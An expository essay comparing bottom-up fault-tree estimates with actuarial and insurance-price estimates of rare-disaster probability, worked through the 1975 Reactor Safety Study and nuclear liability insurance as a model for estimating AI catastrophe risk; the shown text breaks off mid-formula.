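# Engineering Fault Trees and Market Prices as Estimates of the Probability of AI Catastrophe

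## Two ways to estimate the chance of a rare disaster

Quantitative risk assessment assigns probabilities to harmful events so that people can decide how much to spend on preventing them or insuring against them. For common events, this mostly means counting past cases, as a motor insurer can do with millions of crashes. A disaster that has happened once or never leaves almost no data, but the regulator who licenses a reactor and the insurer who covers it still need a probability.

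Engineers estimate the chance of a rare disaster from the bottom up. They break it into failures of parts whose failure rates are on record, such as pumps and valves, and calculate how often those failures would coincide. Statisticians, insurers and investors work from the top down, using either how often the whole disaster has occurred or the price someone charges to cover its cost. Both kinds of estimate exist for the US nuclear reactors of the 1970s, and they differ by a factor of ten to a hundred.

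The same problem now arises for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. An AI catastrophe is a very large harm that an AI system causes or enables. Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both call on developers to assess large-scale risks from such models but leave the method of calculation largely open.

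### Building up from component failures

A fault tree is a diagram that traces one undesired outcome, called the top event, back to the failures that would cause it. The analyst lists the top event's immediate causes, then the immediate causes of each of those, and stops at failures for which data exist, called basic events. A gate joins each level to the one above. An AND gate produces its output only if all its inputs occur, while an OR gate needs just one.

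The steps in a fault tree have to be small. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a device that should pass on a signal and doesn't. Either the device received the signal and failed to pass it on, or it never received one. An analyst who jumps straight to the missing input leaves the device's own failure out of the tree.

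For independent events, an AND gate multiplies the probabilities of its inputs, and an OR gate with inputs p and q gives 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which is close to p + q when both are small. In practice, analysts first reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets. A cut set is a combination of basic events that would cause the top event, and it is minimal if every event in it is necessary. Analysts then estimate the probability of the top event by multiplying the probabilities within each minimal cut set and adding up the results. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, this estimate is accurate to about 10% as long as the basic events have probabilities below 0.1. Large trees can have more than a million minimal cut sets, so the software usually discards the least likely ones. The list of cut sets is useful even without probabilities, because a cut set with only one event identifies a part whose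 failure alone would cause the top event.

For example, a plant that needs electricity at all times draws power from the grid and keeps two diesel generators, either of which can carry the load alone. The top event is the loss of all power. The grid fails 0.1 times a year, and each generator fails 1 time in 100 when needed. The tree has one AND gate with three inputs, so its only minimal cut set is the failure of the grid and both generators. The expected frequency is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year, or once in 100,000 years.

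That multiplication is only right if the generators fail independently. Two generators of the same make, with fuel from the same delivery and maintenance by the same crew, probably don't. When one cause disables several safeguards at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The simplest way to include such failures is to estimate what fraction of a component's failures come from shared causes (the "beta factor") and give those failures their own cut set. Suppose the fraction is 5%.

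| Minimal cut set | All failures independent | 5% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Grid fails, and each generator fails separately | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 | 0.1 × 0.0095 × 0.0095 = 0.000009 |
| Grid fails, and one cause disables both generators | none | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005 |
| Total per year | 0.00001 | 0.000059 |

The estimate rises sixfold, to about 6 in 100,000 a year, and most of that comes from the shared cause. A third generator of the same kind would hardly help if the shared cause disables all three. The independent cut set would become about a hundred times less likely, but the total would fall only from 5.9 to 5.0 in 100,000 a year.

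The gap widens as the parts become more reliable. Stamatelatos and colleagues work through an example with three redundant components that each fail 1 time in 1,000. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a billion. If 1% of failures have a common cause, the chance is 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times higher. The common causes they list are mundane, such as check valves installed backwards and not tested afterwards.

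An event tree runs in the opposite direction, starting from an initiating event, here the grid failure, and branching at each safeguard according to whether it works. Multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of the outcome at its end. Each probability is conditional on what has already happened along the path, which makes dependence easy to see. Once the first generator has failed, the second fails about 6 times in 100, whereas the calculation that treated the failures as independent assumed 1 in 100. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines the two diagrams, using an event tree to lay out the possible accidents and a fault tree at each branch point to supply the chance that the safeguard fails.

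The round numbers in this example are plausible. *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 2023 Update* (Johnson and Ma, 2024) reports that operating US reactors lost outside power at a rate of 0.024 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) between 2009 and 2023. *System Study* (Ma, 2025) lists 8 failures in 3,828 attempts to start a backup generator at US plants in 2024, or about 0.2%. Generators can also fail after starting. A component with a constant failure rate λ has a 1 − e^(−λt) chance of failing within a time t, so 6 failures in 7,589 hours of running imply a 1.9% chance of failure over 24 hours. At plants that need one working generator out of two, the mean probability that emergency power fails at some point in 24 hours is 0.003. Multiplying this by 0.024 gives about 7 in 100,000 per reactor-year. This result is close to the invented example only by luck, and it overstates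 the chance of real trouble because outside power often returns well before the 24 hours are up.

These records also show shared causes. Six incidents, each affecting more than one reactor at the same site, account for 13 of the 43 losses of outside power that Johnson and Ma counted.

Every input to a tree is uncertain, so the probability of the top event is uncertain too. Analysts usually give each input a probability distribution, most often a lognormal one specified by a median and an "error factor". Dividing the median by the error factor gives the 5th percentile, and multiplying gives the 95th. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value for each input, calculates the probability of the top event, and repeats this 10,000 times or more. When the inputs are lognormal and the calculation is a plain product, an analyst can work out the range by hand. The shared-cause cut set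 above multiplies three numbers: the grid's failure rate, the generator's failure probability and the 5%. If each has an error factor of 3 and they vary independently, their product has an error factor of about 6.7. A median of 5 in 100,000 then has a 5th percentile of about 7 in a million and a 95th of about 3 in 10,000.

Real ranges can be much wider. For plants that need one of their two generators, Ma gives a 5th percentile of 0.0000008 and a 95th percentile of 0.01, around the mean of 0.003. Part of that range comes from design differences between plants, so it overstates the uncertainty about any single plant.

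The shared fraction is often the hardest input to estimate, because it requires a record of rare failures. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, estimate such fractions from US reactor records for 2006 to 2020. Only five reactors have more than one of a particular type of emergency pump, and those pumps had no common-cause failures in the fifteen years. The published values for that pump are therefore the same as, or close to, the generic assumption used to start the calculation. The bottom-up method is meant to compensate for a lack of recorded disasters, but here there are also too few recorded failures to estimate one of its inputs well.

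A more serious weakness is that the calculated range doesn't account for faults missing from the tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues acknowledge that a fault tree contains only the faults the analyst considers realistic. They add that analysts generally leave out "errors of commission", in which an operator does something wrong rather than failing to do something right, because nobody can list all the wrong things a person might do. The economist Wood points out in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* that every omitted path to the accident makes the total too low. Monte Carlo simulation doesn't correct this, because it only varies the numbers already in the tree.

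### Reading a probability from the record

The top-down method avoids that problem, because a count of actual disasters includes those with causes nobody foresaw. An actuarial estimate divides the number of events by the exposure, which is the amount of activity in which they could have occurred. Faults in the switchyard, where a plant connects to the grid, disconnected operating US reactors from the grid 9 times in 1,362 reactor-years, so the estimated rate is 9/1,362, or 0.0066 per reactor-year.

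The standard model for such counts is the Poisson distribution. If events arrive independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of exactly k events in an exposure T is (λT)^k × e^(−λT) / k!. For zero events this simplifies to e^(−λT), which can be used to assess how much evidence a clean record provides about λ.

Wood considers 500 reactor-years without a catastrophic accident. Dividing zero accidents by 500 gives a probability of zero, which nobody believes. A common convention is to assume that one accident is about to happen, which gives a rate of 1 in 500 per reactor-year. This estimate is pessimistic, but the true rate could still be higher. If it were 1 in 300, there would be a 19% chance of seeing no accident in 500 reactor-years. A firmer upper bound is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no accident. That rate is about 3/T, where T is the number of reactor-years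 observed, or 1 in 167 per reactor-year in this case.

A record of 500 clean reactor-years does little to distinguish between very low accident rates. The chance of such a record is 95% if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and 99.95% if it is 1 in a million. Someone who thought these two rates equally plausible before seeing the record should still think them almost equally plausible afterward.

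Bayesian statisticians handle a count of zero by starting from a prior distribution, which represents what they assume before seeing any data, and updating it with the data. The prior in Johnson and Ma in effect adds half an event to the count. For the switchyard faults, this raises the estimate only slightly, from 0.0066 to 0.0070. Grid disturbances that cut power to reactors during shutdown never occurred in 121 reactor-years, so the mean estimate of 0.004 comes entirely from the added half event, divided by 121. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile spans a factor of about a thousand, from 0.000016 to 0.016.

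All this assumes a constant rate. Wood notes that accidents may become more likely as plants age. The assumption is much harder to defend for frontier AI, because the models people use are replaced within months by ones with new capabilities, so a year without a catastrophe in 2024 is weak evidence about the risk in 2027.

### Reading a probability from a price

When the historical record is too thin to estimate a probability, someone may still be willing to bet on whether a disaster will happen. An insurer takes a premium each year and promises to pay if the disaster occurs, up to a maximum called the policy limit. The expected loss is the probability of the disaster times the size of the loss, usually stated per year and often as a percentage of the sum insured. Over many years and policies, the premiums have to cover the expected loss.

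Running this backwards gives a market-implied probability. If s is the share of the premium left for losses after expenses, and if the disaster would always use up the whole limit, then

p = s × premium / limit

Say an insurer charges $20,000 a year for $10 million of cover and spends 40% of its premiums on brokers, staff and other costs. Then p = 0.6 × 20,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0012, or about 1 in 830 a year.

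Wood argues that such figures deserve attention because an insurer makes money by judging correctly and loses money by judging badly. The insurer need not have thought of the number. Wood compares this to drivers who buckle their seat belts, and so reveal something about how they see the danger without having calculated anything. But 1 in 830 is the probability at which the insurer would break even on the policy, so an insurer that expects a profit must believe the true chance of paying out is lower.

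How far the true probability is below this estimate depends on what else is in the premium. Dividing the premium by the payout gives the right probability only if insurers earn no more than normal profits and are indifferent to risk, and both conditions are doubtful for disasters. Insurers often cover very large hazards through pools, which weakens competition. They also have reason to worry about risk. Suppose the true probability is 1 in 2,000 a year. An insurer that set aside exactly the expected loss, $5,000 a year, would need 2,000 years to save up for a single $10 million claim, and the claim could come in the second year. Early and late claims average out across many small, unrelated policies but not for one enormous hazard, so the insurer charges extra to cover it.

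This extra is the risk load, the part of a premium charged for bearing uncertainty, on top of expected loss and expenses. The risk multiple is the total price of cover divided by its expected loss. With a known multiple the formula becomes

p = premium / (risk multiple × limit)

If the multiple in the example is 4, the probability is 20,000 / (4 × 10,000,000), or 1 in 2,000. The $20,000 then consists of $5,000 for expected loss, $8,000 for expenses and $7,000 for risk load and profit. But calculating a risk multiple requires the expected loss, which is what the analyst is trying to find. For a disaster without a record, the analyst has to take the multiple from another kind of insurance where models or experience supply the expected loss. The implied probability is only as reliable as that choice. A multiple of 2 would have given 1 in 1,000, and a multiple of 10, 1 in 5,000.

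The policy limit distorts the result in two further ways. First, many disasters would cost less than the limit, and the premium covers those too, so an event that typically uses up half the limit must be about twice as likely as the formula implies. Second, a $10 million policy pays the same amount for a $10 million accident as for a $10 billion one, so its premium can't be used to estimate the chance of the larger accident separately. An insurer's refusal to sell more cover is also hard to interpret, because the insurer may fear the larger disaster, or may think it very unlikely but still be unwilling to risk bankruptcy if that judgment is wrong.

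Bond yields and prediction-market prices need similar corrections before anyone can treat them as probabilities, although the details differ.

### Making sure that two estimates describe the same thing

Two estimates can be compared only if they share a top event, a period and a unit of exposure. A mismatch in one of these can easily produce a larger gap between the estimates than any real disagreement about the risk.

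The definition of the top event determines the shape of the tree. One example in Stamatelatos and colleagues is a pipe with a source at one end, a receiver at the other, and two valves in between. If the top event is "no flow to the receiver", it occurs when the source fails or either valve blocks. If the top event is "unwanted flow to the receiver", it occurs only when the source releases fluid and both valves let it through. If each fault has a probability of 1 in 100, the probability of the top event is about 3 in 100 under the first definition and 1 in a million under the second.

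Differences in period and exposure are easier to fix, because analysts can often convert estimates to a common basis. An accident rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year means 1 in 100 per year for a fleet of a hundred reactors, and a 26% chance of at least one accident in thirty years. These figures describe the same risk, but the first and last differ by a factor of 2,600 if compared without conversion. Converting requires a fixed definition of the system. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) advises analysts to set the system's boundaries in time and space before they begin. A study of a telephone might cover only the handset or include the whole exchange, depending on which fault is of interest.

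These boundaries are unsettled for AI. Jackson and colleagues set the boundary around the complete AI system, including its tools and interfaces, not just the model. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) add that an assessment has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. They say methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, partly because what a model can do depends on the tools and instructions people give it. The unit of exposure could be a model, a developer, a year of use or the whole world. If each of ten developers has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a given disaster in a year, the chance for the whole world is about 1 in 100.

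The top event varies most of all. "AI catastrophe" can mean an insured loss of about a hundred million dollars, for example from an AI-assisted cyberattack. It can also mean an attack on a power grid, an engineered pathogen that kills thousands or millions of people, the loss of human control over AI systems, or, at the extreme, human extinction. Insurance premiums can help estimate the probability of the smaller losses, but no one could collect on a policy against extinction, so its price would reveal very little about how likely extinction is.

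Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 5%, while an insurer's prices imply a 1 in 100 chance each year of a $100 million loss. Spread evenly over 74 years, the forecaster's figure is about 1 in 1,400 a year. The two could hold identical views about AI even though the insurer's figure is about fourteen times higher, because most events that would cost an insurer $100 million would leave nearly everyone alive.

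## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and its fault trees

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to know how likely a serious reactor accident was. Its main earlier study, from 1957, had only tried to set an upper limit on the damage. As the historian Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rasmussen proposed to calculate this probability with fault trees, using more powerful computers and a growing record of how components had performed.

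The *Reactor Safety Study* took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had succeeded the AEC as regulator, published it in October 1975 as report WASH-1400. In its instructions of August 1972, the AEC had warned that existing knowledge probably wouldn't permit a complete analysis of unlikely accidents. Earlier calculations of this kind had tended to give failure probabilities so small that they contradicted experience.

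### From a broken pipe to a release of radioactivity

Rasmussen's team modelled two reactors. Surry 1, in Virginia, is a pressurized water reactor, which keeps the water around its core from boiling and makes steam in a separate circuit. Peach Bottom 2, in Pennsylvania, is a boiling water reactor, which makes steam in the reactor vessel itself. Each was the largest reactor of its type about to start operating. The team applied the results to the 100 reactors it expected the US to have by about 1980. It argued that this would, if anything, overstate the risk, because about two-thirds of the 100 would be newer designs.

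Only a melted core could release a large amount of radioactivity. Without cooling, the core can melt even after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. The study's initiating events were therefore pipe breaks, which drain the cooling water, and "transients", meaning anything that forces the reactor to shut down. Transients happened about ten times a year at each reactor.

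The team had planned to use only fault trees. It found that they worked well for single systems but poorly for interactions between safety systems, so it added event trees, each starting from a pipe break or a transient.

For Surry, the event trees allowed about 130,000 sequences. The analysts struck out most of them because they made no physical sense, such as those in which electric pumps ran without electricity. That left roughly a thousand sequences ending in a melted core. The team sorted Surry's sequences into 38 physically distinct cases, calculated how much radioactivity would escape in each, and grouped the results into nine release categories, seven of them for melted cores. A final model combined each category with weather records and census data to estimate deaths, illnesses and property damage.

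The failure rates came mostly from outside the nuclear industry, from places such as coal-fired power stations and chemical plants, because a few hundred reactor-years were too few to show how often most components failed. The team used nuclear records as a check. Specialists raised the rates for parts that would have to work in radiation or hot steam. Records of human error were sparse, so the team filled the gaps with judgment. Most failure rates had an uncertainty range spanning a factor of 10 or 100, and the team used a Monte Carlo simulation to carry those ranges through to the results.

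### One accident at Surry

One of the more important sequences at Surry starts with the loss of power from the grid, which also disables the plant's normal means of removing heat after a shutdown. A backup, the auxiliary feedwater system, should then pump water to the steam generators. If it fails and power doesn't return within about an hour, the core melts. If power returns between one and three hours after the start, it is too late to save the core, but it can still run the systems that cool the containment building and wash radioactivity out of its air.

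| Step | Rate or probability | Running result per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power fails | 0.2 per reactor-year | 0.2 |
| Auxiliary feedwater fails | 0.00015 | 0.00003 |
| Power does not return within about an hour | 0.2 | 0.000006 |
| Power does not return in time to run the containment systems | 0.5 | 0.000003 |
| Pressure ruptures the containment building | 0.6 | 0.0000018 |

The second step shows why the team couldn't just multiply standard failure rates. Auxiliary feedwater fails 4 times in 100,000 when grid power is available, but 15 times in 100,000 when it isn't, because some of the pumps then depend on the plant's diesel generators. Surry's two reactors shared one of those generators, which could serve only one of them in an emergency. An analyst who ignored the effect of losing grid power on the pumps would have underestimated the probability of the whole sequence by a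 factor of almost four.

The result, about 2 in a million per reactor-year, belongs to the second of the nine release categories. In that category the release begins about two and a half hours into the accident and lasts half an hour. Around 70% of the core's iodine and half its cesium escape, and people nearby have about an hour's warning.

The number of deaths then depends on the wind. The team drew 90 weather samples from a year of records at each of six typical sites, and divided the surroundings of the reactor sites into sectors by population. It estimated that the worst weather occurred less than 10% of the time and that fewer than 1% of sectors were densely populated. Multiplying 2 in a million by 0.1 and 0.01 gives a probability of 2 in a billion per reactor-year that this accident happens in the worst weather and affects a densely populated sector.

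### The results

Adding up the categories gives about 6 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years for Surry and 3 for Peach Bottom. The US had about twice as many reactors of Surry's type as of Peach Bottom's, so the weighted average was 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. For 100 reactors, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

The team expected most core melts to cause no early deaths, meaning deaths within about a year, and about 1 in 170 to cause more than ten. Each row below gives the chance of an accident at least as bad as the one described.

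| Chance per reactor-year | Early deaths | Early illnesses | Fatal cancers per year, later | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (any core melt) | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | under $0.1 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | under 1 | 300 | 170 | $0.9 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 110 | 3,000 | 460 | $3 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 900 | 14,000 | 860 | $8 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3,300 | 45,000 | 1,500 | $14 billion |

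The executive summary used these figures to compare reactors with meteorites. It put the chance of an accident at a hundred reactors killing 1,000 people at 1 in a million per year, about the same as for a meteorite. But the comparison counted only early deaths. The cancers in the table would continue for about thirty years, so the worst accident would eventually cause some 45,000 cancer deaths, compared with 3,300 early deaths. The team pointed out that the cancer deaths would be spread over about 10 million people, among whom 17,000 a year would die of cancer anyway.

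### The case for the method

The method was attractive mainly because it needed no past disasters, since no commercial reactor of the kind under study had ever melted its core. Rasmussen's team also argued that larger errors are acceptable in a risk estimate than in engineering design. If an accident is very unlikely, an estimate that is off by a factor of ten may still be useful.

The Reactor Safety Study also estimated how much different failures contributed to the probability of a core melt at Surry. Large pipe breaks contributed about 3 in a million per reactor-year, while breaks between half an inch and two inches across contributed about 20 in a million. A rupture of the reactor vessel would have affected the overall result only if it were at least 100 times more likely than the study estimated.

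The team sometimes used the trees to find a simple way to reduce risk. At Surry, two valves in a row separated the reactor's high-pressure water from an emergency cooling system built for about a quarter of that pressure. If both failed, the emergency system would probably burst outside the containment building, leaving the core without cooling and letting radioactivity escape. Nobody would notice if just one valve stuck open. This accident accounted for about 7% of the estimated probability of a core melt at Surry and about half that of a second-category release. The team calculated that testing the valves every month would make the accident about 20 times less likely.

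Anyone who disagreed with a number could change it and recalculate. The team published a draft in August 1974, received about 90 letters of comment and revised the report. Analysts still change the numbers in risk models and recalculate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of an emergency pump that is found to have been broken for six months. Analysts can set its chance of working to zero to calculate how much the broken pump increased the plant's risk.

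There was also some evidence that the numbers were realistic. Two safety systems had enough operating history to check, and their predicted and observed failure rates agreed to within about a factor of two. A. E. Green, who ran a British reliability service, reported that observed failure rates for some 50 system elements were within a factor of four of the predictions. These comparisons covered only equipment, while a core melt depends on many pieces of equipment and people at once. NASA endorsed the method but didn't use the numerical part on its own projects because it had too little relevant data. Congress's General Accounting Office concluded that nobody could accurately predict the reliability of major new systems. The study's team replied that reactors weren't new in this sense, because their components were similar to those in many other industries.

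### What the trees left out

The most basic objection was that the trees might leave out important accidents, which is usually called the completeness problem. The team admitted that it couldn't prove it had included them all, but it thought a serious omission unlikely because it had searched systematically and because any large release of radioactivity required the core to melt.

The Reactor Safety Study had judged, without calculating, that electrical fires would add little to the risk. In March 1975, before the study was finished, a fire burned through electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama and disabled many of its safety systems. After analyzing how close the plant had come to a core melt, the study estimated the risk from such fires at about 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, a fifth of the total from all other causes. It concluded that its original judgment still held, since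 an extra 20% was well within its uncertainty. That conclusion follows from the numbers, but the study made the estimate only after an actual fire, and it warned that one fire might not be typical.

The Reactor Safety Study excluded sabotage because it found no convincing way to estimate how often people would attempt it. The study still considered successful sabotage improbable.

The team considered common-cause failures the most uncertain part of its work. It handled many of them well, as the shared generator at Surry shows. Where engineering knowledge was insufficient, it sometimes chose a value between two extremes. For earthquakes, it assumed that a strong one had a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling any given safety system and that the core would melt only if two systems failed. The chance of both failing would be 1 in a million if the failures were independent, and 1 in 1,000 if one always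 accompanied the other. The team took the geometric mean of the two, about 3 in 100,000, and estimated 1 earthquake-induced melt in 10 million reactor-years. No data supported using this midpoint. Assuming full dependence would have made the estimated chance of a melt in such an earthquake about 30 times higher.

Human error caused similar trouble. Operator mistakes, testing and maintenance contributed substantially to the failure probability of about half the safety systems, yet the data on them were poor. After a large pipe break, for example, operators had to realign the cooling system by hand, and the chance that this stage would fail depended largely on how likely they were to make a mistake. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) counts more than 700 forced shutdowns of US reactors due to operator error since the mid-1970s. Most were harmless, but they show how often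 operators made mistakes. In 2000 the Union of Concerned Scientists still complained that risk studies assumed far fewer worker mistakes than operating experience showed.

The Reactor Safety Study put the uncertainty in the probability of a given accident at a factor of five in either direction. That range looks too narrow because it couldn't account for unanalyzed fires or unmeasured dependence between failures.

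### The reviewers' verdict

In 1977 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of nuclear power, published *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors*, which adjusted the study's figures to show how large the errors might be but did not attempt a complete recalculation. When Wood converted both sets of results into dollars, the group's version had consequences 10 to 100 times greater at any given probability.

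This multiple applies to the damage, and it can change the probability of a given amount of damage by an even larger multiple. If the property damage in the results table were ten times as large, an accident with a chance of 1 in a million would cost $9 billion. In the original table, damage on that scale has a chance of slightly less than 1 in 100 million, so the change makes a $9 billion accident more than a hundred times as likely.

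The NRC had meanwhile set up its own seven-member review group in July 1977, under the physicist Harold Lewis, to clarify what the study had achieved and assess the criticisms. The group included Frank von Hippel, a physicist who had criticized the study, and Walter Loewenstein, who worked for the electricity industry's research institute.

In September 1978, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues reported in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that they could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were sure that its error ranges were much too narrow. They blamed thin data, questionable statistical methods and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. They also found the study very hard to follow in detail, which weakens the claim that outsiders could inspect and correct it. They thought its executive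 summary described its contents poorly.

They refused to say which way the error ran because the study had errors in both directions, and nobody knew which were larger. Omitting accidents could only lower its estimate, but its pessimistic assumptions raised it. For example, the study counted a partly working safety system as a failed one and treated any damage to the core as a complete melt.

Lewis's group still considered fault trees and event trees sound and urged the NRC to use them more widely. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable, but it kept the method. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

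### How the estimates moved

Later studies usually report core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that damage or melt the core. By the mid-1980s, analysts had produced separate probabilistic risk assessments for a number of US plants. Dubin and Rothwell cite a range from 0.0002% to 0.1% per reactor-year. The 1975 figure, 0.005%, lies inside that range, but the range spans a factor of 500, which casts doubt on using two reactors to represent a hundred.

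The NRC's updated meltdown estimate in 1985 was 0.03% per reactor per year, or about 1 in 3,300, six times the 1975 figure. That April the *New York Times* reported that the agency saw a 50-50 chance of a meltdown by 2005. At the updated rate, a hundred reactors running for twenty years would be expected to have 0.6 meltdowns, giving a 45% chance of at least one, close to the reported odds. The 1975 rate would have given about 10%.

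Comparing the same reactors at two dates is more informative. In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission completed *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150), which covered five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom. The table gives expected core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. The 1975 figures for fires and earthquakes are the team's estimates for reactors in general, which it did not include in its published total.

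| Cause | Surry, 1975 | Surry, 1990 | Peach Bottom, 1975 | Peach Bottom, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures inside the plant | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0.45 |
| Fires | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Earthquakes | 0.01 | 2.5 to 12 | 0.01 | 0.3 to 7.7 |

The earthquake figures are ranges because two groups of experts disagreed about how often strong earthquakes occur. The 1990 figures are means, while the 1975 figures come from medians, which are usually lower, so small differences between the two sets mean little.

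The earthquake figures differ far more, with the 1990 estimates for Surry 250 to 1,200 times higher than the 1975 team's general figure. The increase came from better analysis of how shaking damages equipment and how often strong shaking occurs. The 1990 rows add up to about 8 to 17 for Surry and 3 to 10 for Peach Bottom, compared with published totals of 6 and 3 in 1975. The estimates for failures inside the plants had fallen, but the newly counted causes outweighed that drop at Surry and may have done so at Peach Bottom.

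Better models sometimes raised the estimates for familiar accidents too. The Reactor Safety Study estimated that core melts following a loss of grid power at Surry would occur about 0.6 times per 100,000 reactor-years. NUREG-1150 estimated about 2.7 for accidents in which the plant lost all its alternating-current power, partly because analysts now included leaks from the main coolant pump seals, which can overheat in a blackout.

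Other changes reflect real improvements. The initial NUREG-1150 estimate for the Zion plant in Illinois was about 34 per 100,000, mostly because so much equipment depended on one cooling-water system. The owner arranged a backup supply, and the estimate fell to about 6. The grid has also become more dependable. The Reactor Safety Study assumed that a reactor would lose outside power once every five years, but from 2009 to 2023 the rate was about once every forty. With everything else unchanged, that difference would make the blackout sequence at Surry about eight times less likely.

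Changes in the plant and changes in the model are often hard to separate. The leading accident modeled for Peach Bottom in 1975 began with an ordinary shutdown, after which every means of removing heat failed and pressure eventually burst the containment building. By 1990 operators had procedures for venting steam before that happened, which made the plant safer, but analysts were also more willing to assume that the operators would succeed.

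Most current probabilistic risk assessments of US plants estimate a core damage frequency between about 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Estimates near the bottom of that range often cover only failures inside the plant, so comparing them with totals that include fires and earthquakes can make a plant look much safer than it is.

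## What insurers charged for the same reactors

When the Reactor Safety Study appeared in 1975, insurers had been selling cover for US reactors for more than fifteen years. They had to set a price with almost no claims to go on. Several analysts have since worked out what chance of an accident that price implied.

### The pools and the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, companies hesitated to build reactors because one accident could lead to claims far larger than they could pay. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to protect the industry from such claims and to guarantee some money for victims. Private insurers would provide only $60 million of cover, so the government added $500 million at low rates. The Act capped a reactor owner's liability at the total of $560 million.

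Insurers usually spread losses over many customers, but there were few reactors to insure, so they spread the risk over many companies and years instead (Bailey, Blake and colleagues, *The Price-Anderson Act*, 1998). They formed pools that set one price for each reactor and gave every member company a fixed share of the premiums and claims. The main pool, called American Nuclear Insurers since 1978, passes much of its risk to similar pools abroad and other reinsurers (69% in 1998).

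The pool's liability policies cover harm to the public. Reactor owners buy separate insurance for damage to the plant itself.

The Act requires owners of large reactors to buy as much private liability cover as insurers will sell. In 1975 Congress added a second layer, in which all reactor owners share the cost of an accident at any one reactor. By late 1982 this layer had replaced the government's cover for large reactors.

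| Year | Private insurance | Next layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | $500 million from the government | $560 million |
| 1973 | $95 million | $465 million from the government | $560 million |
| 1987 | $160 million | about $500 million from reactor owners | about $660 million |
| 1988 | $200 million | $7.14 billion from reactor owners | $7.34 billion |
| 2025 | $500 million | about $15 billion from reactor owners | over $16 billion |

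The 2025 figures come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, and the total includes a possible 5% surcharge on the owners. In 2025, a site with one reactor paid an average annual premium of $1.1 million for the private layer, or $2,200 per million dollars of cover. Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, so there is no comparable premium from which to infer a probability.

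### Denenberg's calculation for Three Mile Island

In November 1973 Herbert Denenberg, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, testified at the licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant. Wood reports that he used the price of insurance to estimate the chance of a serious accident. The first million dollars of cover on a typical reactor cost $32,500 a year. The price of each additional million fell in steps until cover reached $40 million, then stayed at $1,000. Denenberg assumed that expenses took 42% of premiums, leaving 58% for claims.

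| Layer of cover | Premium per $1 million | Left for claims | Implied chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $32,500 | $18,850 | 1 in 53 |
| $2–5 million | $16,250 | $9,425 | 1 in 106 |
| $6–10 million | $6,500 | $3,770 | 1 in 265 |
| $11–20 million | $3,250 | $1,885 | 1 in 531 |
| $21–40 million | $1,625 | $943 | 1 in 1,061 |
| $41–95 million | $1,000 | $580 | 1 in 1,724 |

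A layer pays out only after damage has used up the layers below it, so each row gives the chance of an accident at least that costly to the public. Denenberg himself highlighted the last row, usually rounded to 1 in 1,700. (Wood's manuscript prints this probability as 0.0058 in one place, but $580 divided by $1 million is 0.00058.)

These figures differ greatly from the Reactor Safety Study's, even for accidents of the same size. Wood calculates that the study implies a 1 in 33,000 chance per reactor-year of an accident with $25 million in damage. The insurers' price for that layer implies a chance of 1 in 1,061, about thirty times higher. For the study to be right, expected loss could account for only about $30 of the $1,625 premium, a risk multiple of more than 50.

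### Two later calculations

Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, rejected using separate layers. Owners had to buy every layer on sale, so insurers may not have cared how they divided the total price. In Denenberg's figures, the whole $95 million policy cost $250,000. If every claim used the full limit, 58% of that premium would imply a chance of 1 in 655, compared with 1 in 1,724 from the top layer alone.

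Chernick and colleagues used the whole premium and this formula:

p = premium × share left after expenses × share of losses from major accidents / average cost of a major accident

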